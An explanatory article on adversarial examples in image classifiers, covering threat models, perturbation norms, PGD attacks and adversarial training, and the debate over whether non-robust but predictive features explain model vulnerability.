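# Adversarial examples, the gap between accuracy and robustness, and why there is no single standard threat model

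## What are an adversarial example and a threat model?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, from image recognition, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a model that had identified the object correctly now misidentifies it. Spam written to get past a filter is an older example. Whether a model withstands such inputs depends on who attacks it and how, so researchers define a threat model, which states their assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

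Most of the models in question are classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the list of pixel values that make up an image, and returns one of a fixed number of labels. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written $\theta$. To train it, a developer collects inputs with their correct labels $y$, picks a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ that is large when the model gives the correct label little weight, and adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to bring the average loss down:

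$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution. The loss is a convenient stand-in for standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. The formula does not cover inputs that someone has tampered with. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, conclude that adversarial examples should not really surprise anyone, because training lowers the average loss and developers had only assumed that this would also make models resistant to attack.

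### Two definitions

Researchers use the term "adversarial example" in a narrow and a wide sense. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined it for images that a network had classified correctly until a barely perceptible change made it fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, formalize this narrow sense: $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ here measures distance from the natural input $x$ and $\epsilon$ is a small budget. (Researchers differ on whether the model must have classified $x$ correctly.) The definition is still in common use, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). It is also practical, because if the change is too small to alter what the picture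 shows, the old label still applies and nobody has to look at the new picture to decide whether the model is wrong.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer the wide sense, which covers any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it was made by changing an existing input. If a spammer writes a new message that gets past the filter, that message is an adversarial example in the wide sense but not in the narrow one, because there is no original $x$ to compare it with.

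Even an attacker who starts from an original input has little reason to stay as close to it as possible. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), calls the belief that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed the field's main misconception about these attacks. An input that barely crosses the boundary between two labels stops working as soon as the defender moves that boundary slightly. A sensible attacker uses the whole perturbation budget and aims for a high-confidence error.

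### From spam filters to image recognition

The work on spam came first. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam message past a linear filter, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. The spammer misspells the words that count most against the message and adds words typical of legitimate mail. For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade, and in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy fooled a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in only 0.025% of cases. Biggio and Roli point out that this strategy was suited to linear models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes an attack that uses the gradient of the detector's score to find the direction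 in which the score falls fastest, then moves the input that way, up to a maximum distance. This evaded nonlinear models too, including neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar attack in the same year without having security in mind. They wanted to understand what image networks learn, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a chosen wrong label $l$:

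$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected the background or the shape of the object to change. Instead, the altered image looked like the original photograph, but the network classified it as an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues also compared designed changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Designed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the model still classified about half of them correctly. So these networks were vulnerable to changes in particular directions that random noise almost never hits, rather than fragile in general.

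### The perturbation set

To measure robustness, a researcher has to specify which changes the attacker may make. The set of allowed changes is called the perturbation set, written $\Delta$. It is usually a ball, meaning all changes $\delta$ whose size, measured by an Lp norm, is at most $\epsilon$. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. L0 counts how many values have changed, and is usually grouped with the norms although it is not strictly one. On images, L∞ and L2 attacks typically make faint changes across the whole picture, while L1 attacks leave scattered, conspicuous specks. $\Delta$ can also be a set other than a ball, such as all small rotations of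 an image, or all additions to a PDF file that remove none of its content.

A linear classifier shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose it takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, it has 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and the score is the weighted sum of the inputs. One correctly labelled image scores 1.0 above the threshold.

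Let the attacker first change every input by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. The best plan is to lower each input that has a positive weight and raise each one that has a negative weight. (Assume that no input sits so close to 0 or 1 that it lacks the room.) A single input then contributes only $0.02 \times 8/255 \approx 0.0006$, but all the contributions push the same way:

$$\epsilon \,\|w\|_1 = \frac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.02 \approx 1.93$$

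The score ends up 0.93 below the threshold, so the label flips. Changing each input by a little over 4/255 would have been enough. If the attacker had tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each input, the contributions would have mostly cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.035.

If the attacker instead has an L2 budget of 0.5, the label cannot change. The weight vector has length $0.02 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.11$, so a change of length 0.5 can move the score by at most $0.5 \times 1.11 \approx 0.55$, which is not enough. An attacker who may change only one input can do even less, because moving that input all the way from 0 to 1 moves the score by 0.02, and changing the label would take more than fifty such changes. The same model on the same image is therefore fragile or safe depending on which $\Delta$ the researcher chose. The budgets are unequal,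 since the L∞ attack has an L2 length of about 1.74, over three times the second attacker's budget. But the model's weights contain no information about which of these budgets a real attacker would have, so the researcher has to get that information from somewhere else.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, base their explanation of why adversarial examples exist on this arithmetic. The L∞ size of the change stays at $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, while its effect on the score grows in proportion to their number. They tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and an L∞ change of 0.25 raised the error to 99%. The calculation is exact for linear models but a doubtful approximation for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that real networks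 bend more along the attack direction than along a random one, the opposite of what the purely linear account predicts.

### Measuring and training against the worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right whatever change from $\Delta$ the attacker makes, so a single harmful change is enough to make an input count as wrong. Average performance over random changes is a poor guide to robust accuracy because it can hide rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

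The corresponding training goal replaces the loss on each input with the worst loss that the attacker can cause there. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this formula the standard way to state the problem (they write $\mathcal{S}$ for the set):

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\right]$$

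The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimization outside them. If the developer could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no input would have a harmful change in $\Delta$. The formula does not include changes outside $\Delta$, so a low value does not guarantee robustness to them.

For a deep network nobody can usually solve the inner problem exactly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an L∞ set repeats the step

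$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left[\,x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss. PGD moves every value a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. If the result is outside the allowed set, the projection $\Pi$ moves it to the nearest allowed point, and PGD repeats the process from there. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step of this kind and works well only where the loss is nearly linear. The 2013 attack by Biggio and colleagues already used repeated steps and projection.

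In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training inputs against the current model, then updates the parameters on the altered inputs with their correct labels. The result depends on how close PGD comes to finding the maximum loss. To check this, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better on those networks, but they acknowledge that it isn't proof, because an isolated point with a much higher loss could still exist.

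The same uncertainty affects every published robust accuracy figure measured by attack. Researchers run the attacks they have and report the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly, so a stronger attack can later lower the figure but never raise it. Each figure also applies to only one value of $\epsilon$. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy as $\epsilon$ increases instead, because a model that is more accurate than another without an attack may be less accurate when $\epsilon$ is large enough.

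### The threat model

The perturbation set is only part of a threat model, which also describes the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes these goals as $C(x^{adv}) \ne y$ and $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$, where $C$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $y^*$ the chosen label. Some errors may not matter. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries about harmful programs that pass as harmless, but perhaps not about an attacker who gets a harmless program blocked.

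An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Grey-box access is in between. These terms can be slightly misleading, because even a black-box attacker on an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and can guess roughly what the training data looked like.

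Keeping a model secret gives it only limited protection, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, a property called transfer. An attacker can train a substitute on similar data, use full knowledge of the substitute to make adversarial examples, and send them to the real target. In their first measurements, Szegedy and colleagues found that transfer rates varied widely. Examples made for one linear digit classifier caused error rates of 48.1% and 47% in two small neural networks that had classified the original training images perfectly. Examples made for either of those networks fooled the other in only 6.6% and 20.3% of cases.

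Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box tests remain the most common kind in robustness research because they permit the strongest attacks. Measured accuracy can differ greatly between white-box and black-box attacks. In 2017, the best network Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, was 46% accurate against their strongest white-box attack and 64% accurate against black-box and transfer attacks.

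An attacker's capabilities include $\Delta$, whether they can also tamper with the training data, how much computation they have, and whether they must start from a given input. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom in choosing the input, from changes that no human could detect to no restriction at all.

Without these details, a claim of robustness is hard to test. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack within that limit refutes the claim. An attack with a small L∞ change that exceeds the L2 limit may be well worth knowing about, but Carlini and colleagues would not count it as a break, because the claim never covered it. Attack success rates, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, also depend on the threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on physical AI systems, warns against comparing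 these rates directly across threat models, because the rate at which a hidden trigger planted during training produces a chosen action and the rate at which a printed patch disrupts a task measure different risks.

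## Do models rely on patterns that people do not use?

The arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large change in a model's score, but not why training gives weight to patterns so faint that an attacker can reverse them without altering what a person sees. The best-known explanation, from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), is that the faint patterns really do predict the label. On this account, photographs of cats differ from photographs of dogs in ways that people don't notice. These differences hold in new photographs as well as in the training set, and a model trained only for accuracy uses them alongside ears and tails. An attacker can therefore change the model's answer by reversing the faint patterns, without changing the ears and tails.

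Earlier explanations mostly treated adversarial examples as malfunctions. Some researchers blamed overfitting, meaning that the model had learned accidents of its training sample. Others argued that in a space with thousands of dimensions, any decision boundary will pass close to a large share of the inputs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to published comments on the paper, contrast two imaginary worlds. In World 1, the model puts a large weight on a pattern that has nothing to do with the label in new images, and the attacker changes that pattern. In World 2, the attacker reverses a pattern that had been helping the model classify new images correctly. Better training could remove the vulnerability in World 1 by ending the model's reliance on the useless pattern, but in World 2 a model can be free of such faults and still be easy to attack.

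### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. A feature could measure how furry the animal in a picture looks, or it could be a weighted sum of pixels whose weights look like static to a person. To keep the definitions short, they assume two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

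A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if the product of label and feature averages at least $\rho$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

The product is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so the formula asks for a positive correlation between them. (If the correlation is negative, $-f$ is useful instead.)

A feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the average is still at least $\gamma$ after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input:

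$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\min$ is the lowest value the attacker can give the product. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but the second formula fails for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so the feature's worst-case average is negative. The attacker can therefore turn it from evidence for the correct label into evidence against it without leaving $\Delta$.

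A made-up dataset with only two inputs shows how the definitions work. The first input, $x_1$, equals the correct label in 90% of cases and the opposite label in the other 10%. The second, $x_2$, always equals $0.1y$, so it is small but its sign always matches the label. Let $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 10x_2$, and let the two labels be equally common. The usefulness of $f_1$ is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and that of $f_2$ is 1. Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.2. This can lower $y f_1$ by 0.2, which leaves an average of 0.6, but it can lower $y f_2$ by 2, from 1 to −1. So $f_1$ is robust and $f_2$ is not. With a limit of 0.05, the worst case for $f_2$ would be 0.5, so $f_2$ would also be robust.

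Whether a feature is robust thus depends on $\Delta$ as much as on the feature. The definitions do not mention people at all. People come in because researchers usually choose a $\Delta$ whose changes are too small for a person to notice, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. (They also prove, for a simple problem with two Gaussian distributions, that vulnerability arises from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one implied by the data.)

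Usefulness is also an average over many images, so a useful feature can indicate the wrong label on a particular unaltered image. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether non-robust features mislead standard models on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

### Why training for accuracy uses both kinds

In this framework a classifier adds up its features, each with a weight $w_f$, and returns the sign of the total:

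$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \, f(x)\Big)$$

The simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label is the negative of the average product of label and total. When both labels are equally common, the constant $b$ drops out and the loss becomes

$$-\sum_f w_f \;\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,]$$

Only a feature's usefulness matters here. In the two-input example, the loss is $-(0.8\,w_1 + w_2)$, so a unit of weight on the faint input that is never wrong lowers the loss more than a unit on the strong input that is sometimes wrong. The formula has no term for how easily an attacker could reverse either input. Loss functions used in practice are more complicated, but they have no such term either.

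Under adversarial training with a limit of 0.2 and nonnegative weights, the loss in the example becomes $-(0.6\,w_1 - w_2)$. Increasing $w_2$ now raises the loss, so training produces a classifier that ignores $x_2$. That classifier is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. A classifier that relies on $x_2$ alone is always right without an attack and always wrong with one.

The definitions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) treat features one at a time, which may seem too simple, but they allow a feature to be any function of the input. They can therefore handle an example from one of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers, in which two classes of points form concentric circles. Neither coordinate alone identifies the class, but the distance from the centre does, and that distance counts as a feature. The reviewer partly concedes this.

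A more awkward case, which Ilyas and colleagues credit to the researcher Gabriel Goh, is a feature that adds a useful, robust pattern to a useless, brittle one. The sum predicts the label, but an attacker can reverse the prediction by changing only the useless part. The feature therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though the attack on it belongs in World 1. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions include this case but argue that their experiments rule it out, so their argument depends more on the experiments than on the definitions.

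### Rebuilding images from a robust model

If vulnerability comes from non-robust features, even ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust model. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust model to filter them out.

They first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, against L2 changes of up to 0.5. The network was a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier. Its last layer before the output holds a list of numbers, $g(x)$, and the output is a linear function of that list, so they treated these numbers as the features the model uses. For each training image $x$ they picked another training image $x_0$ at random, without regard to its label. Starting from $x_0$, they changed the pixels by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring the network's list of numbers as close as possible to the list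 for $x$:

$$\min_{x_r} \; \| g(x_r) - g(x) \|_2$$

The finished image $x_r$ went into a new training set with the label of $x$.

Gradient descent starts from a random image $x_0$ so that only features the robust model uses should be predictive in the new training set. Ilyas and colleagues assume that it changes those features and leaves the rest of $x_0$ roughly as it was. What remains of $x_0$ has no connection with the label of $x$, so it cannot help a new model predict that label. The restriction to those features holds only approximately, since nobody can check every other feature.

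Finally, they trained a new network on the rebuilt images, without using any attacks during training, and tested it on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with a standard model in place of the robust one.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
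| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust model | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the standard model | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

At the smaller budget, ordinary training on images rebuilt from the robust model gave 48.20% robust accuracy, compared with 4.49% for ordinary training on the original images. The rebuilding process does not explain the gain by itself, because training on control images that went through the same process gave 0.82%. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture, so the rebuilt images were not just transferring the old network's weights. Weak attacks are also an unlikely explanation, because accuracy levelled off at about 48% when Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and tried a second attack.

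Even with this gain, accuracy under attack is well below the 82.48% that adversarial training reached. Part of the shortfall arises because ordinary photographs look different from rebuilt ones. Under attack, a network trained on rebuilt images was 77.33% accurate on its training images, 62.49% on rebuilt images it had not seen, and about 48% on ordinary test images.

People had proposed parts of the usual recipe as the cause of vulnerability, such as the architecture, the optimization method or the number of parameters. Engstrom and colleagues conclude only that none of these parts produces vulnerability on every dataset, since a network with all of them became moderately robust when only the data changed.

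The images in the control tend to look like the random starting picture $x_0$, but their labels come from $x$, so most of them look mislabelled to a person. A network trained only on these images classified 87.68% of normal test images correctly.

### Learning from wrong labels

The second set of experiments tests more directly whether adversarial changes contain useful information. Ilyas and colleagues built the training data in this way:

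1. Train a standard model $C$ on the original images.
2. For each image $x$ with label $y$, choose a target class $t$.
3. Use PGD to find an image close to $x$ that $C$ confidently puts in class $t$:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

4. Put $x_{adv}$ into the new training set with the label $t$.

Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the result with a photograph of a dog. After the attack, it still looks like a dog, but the standard model classifies it as a cat and the new training set labels it a cat. On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, a change of that size alters each value by less than 1% of its range, so the image looks almost the same as the original and the label looks wrong.

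They chose $t$ in two ways. In the random version, they drew a class at random for each image. In the fixed-rule version, they gave all images of one class the label of the next class on the list, so in CIFAR-10's usual order dogs were labeled "frog" and frogs were labeled "horse". They then trained a new network on each version in the ordinary way and tested it on untouched images with their correct labels. They did the same with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

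| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed-rule labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The columns are hard to compare because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in Restricted ImageNet. The networks were never trained on a set in which frog pictures were reliably labeled "frog". They learned about frogs from faint changes to pictures of other things, and much of what they learned worked on pictures of real frogs.

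In World 1 this should not happen. If the attack changes a pattern that is useless on new images, a network trained on the altered images learns to depend on that pattern and fails the test. Goh's composite feature does not explain the result either. The attack would change only the useless part and leave the robust part attached to the wrong label, so under the fixed rule the new network would learn the wrong association.

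### Why the fixed rule is stronger evidence

The fixed-rule networks scored lower, but their scores are harder to explain away, because with random labels an attack can also leave a faint trace of robust features. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with a single feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker can move it by only 0.1, so it is clearly robust. Random relabelling makes the feature independent of the assigned label, so the average product of the two falls to zero. The attack then raises the feature by up to 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by up to 0.1 in every image labelled "dog", which raises the average product to 0.1. This correlation is weak but has the correct sign, so a network could learn the ordinary difference between cats and dogs from it. Goh measured this "robust feature leakage" and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy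 on the random version.

Under a fixed rule, the same trace cannot help. If all cats are labelled "dog" and all dogs are labelled "cat", the feature starts at 1 in every image labelled "dog", and the attack can only lower it to 0.9. In every image labelled "cat", it ends at −0.9. The average product with the assigned label is therefore −0.9. Robust features like this one predict the labels very well during training, but a network that relies on them will confuse real cats and dogs in the test. The 43.7% on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from something else, and the attack had changed the non-robust features.

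Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the fixed-rule network followed the rule, for example by calling a real dog a "frog". It followed the rule on 16.2% of test images and gave the correct label on 43.7%. During training it could predict the labels from what the pictures showed or from the faint changes, and it relied more on the faint changes.

They then repeated the construction with a robust model instead of the standard model $C$. A small attack rarely changes a robust model's answer, so the altered images should contain few patterns that point to $t$. On the fixed-rule version, the new network gave the correct label on only 5.8% of test images and followed the rule on 65.5%, so this time it had learned from what the pictures showed. On the random version it scored 25.2%, still above guessing, and leaked robust features may well be part of the reason. These figures come from the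 end of training. Test accuracy had been higher earlier, but Ilyas and colleagues had no fair way to choose an earlier stopping point, because any images set aside for this would also have had the wrong labels.

Overuse of one test set is also an unlikely explanation, because the random and fixed-rule networks scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs.

It remains uncertain how much models rely on these patterns in ordinary training. The attack drove every image towards class $t$ as far as the budget allowed, so the non-robust patterns in the altered training set may well have been stronger and more regular than in real photographs. A network could therefore rely on them more when trained on that set than when trained on normal data. A NeurIPS reviewer similarly wondered how much the fixed-rule result depends on the size of $\varepsilon$, and the reported experiments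 use only one budget for each dataset. The experiments do establish that such patterns exist, that they predict the label in new images, and that models can learn them through ordinary training even when more visible patterns are available.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea from everyday photographs to medical images, using nearly the same definitions. It compares a robust and a non-robust model, both trained on a set of organ scans, by mapping the pixels that most affect each model's output. The robust model's map followed the anatomy more closely. Non-robust features usually look like noise when researchers isolate them.

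### Why attacks transfer

If adversarial examples exploited accidents of one network's weights, it would be hard to explain why they also fool other networks with different weights and perhaps different training images. The features account explains this transfer by treating non-robust features as part of the data. Two networks that learn the same task will tend to learn many of the same non-robust features, so an attack that reverses a shared feature will mislead both. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues found that the directions along which attacks succeed overlap substantially between models. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that these shared directions correspond to shared features.

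The account also predicts that architectures better at picking up the non-robust features a ResNet-50 uses should be fooled more often by attacks made for a ResNet-50. They tested this on VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50 itself. To measure how readily each architecture learns a ResNet-50's non-robust features, they trained it on the fixed-rule dataset made with a ResNet-50 and recorded its accuracy on normal test images. Separately, they trained each architecture on normal data and counted how often adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50 fooled it. Architectures with higher accuracy in the first test were also easier to fool in the second. The pattern was the same for targeted attacks. This matters because, if altered images merely confused the networks, there would be no reason to expect them to agree on one particular wrong answer.

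Five architectures is a small sample, and it includes the source architecture. A network that resembles a ResNet-50 might do well in the first test and be easy to fool in the second for reasons unrelated to non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provides some separate support. Nakkiran deliberately built adversarial examples that do not transfer. As the features account predicts, networks trained on them did not learn to classify normal images. When Engstrom and colleagues added this dataset to their plot of test accuracy against transfer, it fell close to the existing trend.

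### Two things the argument does not claim

The paper attributes vulnerability to sensitivity to features that generalize well, but a footnote states that the findings do not exclude other causes. The central sentence calls vulnerability "a direct result" of this sensitivity, which sounds like a claim about all adversarial examples, and the title encourages the same reading. After several commentators had responded to this stronger claim, Engstrom and colleagues set out two "non-claims".

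Engstrom and colleagues do not deny that adversarial examples can be bugs, but they argue that fixing every such bug would not be enough. As long as the data contains useful, non-robust features and nothing in training discourages a model from using them, an attacker can reverse those features. Earlier theoretical work had proved that overfitting and high dimensionality can produce adversarial examples that are bugs, and Nakkiran's non-transferable examples are a case in real networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights and do not directly use any predictive pattern in the data.

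Engstrom and colleagues also do not claim that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset. They say only that useful features are "at least partially" responsible for the vulnerability. A predictive pattern in the data harms a model only if the model learns it, and perhaps only some architectures can learn the patterns that matter. The rebuilt images show that changing the data alone can make a network more robust, but they do not show that the data is the only cause.

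## Do such patterns explain all adversarial examples?

Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Since 2019, other researchers have built attacks that work without reversing any predictive pattern, and have questioned whether the faint patterns should be called features. Some have proposed that adversarial examples arise from how a network stores information or from the geometry of large inputs. Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributes.

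### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran suspected that PGD mixes two ingredients. If an attacker pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane", the picture may turn slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and blue is real evidence for a plane. The rest of the change may exploit quirks of that one network. To isolate the quirks, he trained ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design from different random starting points, and searched for a change that minimizes

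$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[\,L(f_i, x, y)\,]$$

The first term falls as the target network $f$'s prediction moves towards the wrong label $t$. The second rises if the other ten networks stop predicting the correct label $y$, so the search has to avoid any pattern that all the networks rely on.

He then checked whether the attacks fooled a newly trained network into giving the same wrong answer. He also repeated the fixed-rule experiment, in which a new network trains on altered images labeled as the next class.

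| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Correct answers after fixed-rule training | Answers that follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attacks fool the target network almost as reliably as PGD does, but they barely transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. So a real network can have adversarial bugs for nearly every image at an ordinary perturbation size.

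Engstrom and colleagues accept this, since their thesis never excluded bugs. But they reject the idea that PGD leaks only a trace of predictive patterns into its changes. If it did, they argue, a network trained under the fixed rule would mostly follow the rule, but theirs gave the correct label more often. Nakkiran's replication only partly supports that argument. With the L2 budget, his network also preferred the correct label, though narrowly. With the L∞ budget, it followed the rule on 40.4% of images and gave the correct label on only 23.7%. That is still far above chance, so the changes do contain predictive patterns, but the attack used to make the data seems to affect how strongly a network prefers them.

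### Fragility from noise and overfitting alone

Nakkiran also designed a dataset that, in any reasonable sense, has no fragile patterns. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all white (every value near +1) or all black (every value near −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each value. One label in ten is wrong. A rule that adds up the values and checks the sign of the total withstands any L∞ change smaller than 0.9, because every value is at least 0.9 from zero.

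He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Shifting each value by 0.01 was then enough to change its prediction on almost every test image.

The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. It lost that robustness later, as training pushed it to fit the wrong labels. A white image labelled "black" differs from the other white images only in its noise, so the network can fit it only by changing its output from one answer to the other over a tiny distance. The example needs both label noise and pixel noise, because without pixel noise all white images would be identical and no network could single out the mislabelled ones. Engstrom and colleagues call this a neat demonstration of a bug. They also count it as support for their view that data matters, since the same kind of network stays robust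 if the labels are clean or it does not overfit.

### Is the definition empty?

Nakkiran calls the formal definition of non-robust features vacuous because even the black and white images have them. The definition allows a feature to be any function of the input. Let $f$ return +1 for a white image and −1 for a black one. Let $f'$ agree with $f$ when all the pixel values lie within 0.1 of +1 or all lie within 0.1 of −1, and return the opposite answer otherwise. The two functions agree on every image in the dataset, so $f'$ is as useful as $f$. But an attacker who may change each value by up to 0.2 can push one value out of range and reverse the output of $f'$. According to Nakkiran, every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart like this, so the definition cannot distinguish one dataset from another.

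Gabriel Goh came at the definition from another side. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in linear models, where $f(x)$ is a weighted sum $a^\top x$, scaled to have variance 1. There the worst-case usefulness is the ordinary usefulness minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The numerator $\|a\|_*$ is the most that a change of size 1 can move the sum, and the denominator is how much the sum varies over the data. Goh broke CIFAR-10's pictures of trucks and frogs into their basic linear patterns and plotted each pattern's usefulness against its robustness. None was clearly both useful and fragile, and the finest-grained patterns were neither very useful nor very robust. Besides his composite feature, he could construct a useful but fragile feature by adding together many fragile and nearly useless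 patterns. At least in linear models, then, a useful non-robust feature looks more like a combination of many weak patterns than a single pattern.

Engstrom and colleagues do not respond directly to the "vacuous" criticism, though they agree with Goh that the field needs a better definition. Their experiments help address the criticism, as they did with the composite feature. An attack on $f'$ would add nothing to an image that helps classify untouched images, so a network trained on such attacks would fail the fixed-rule test.

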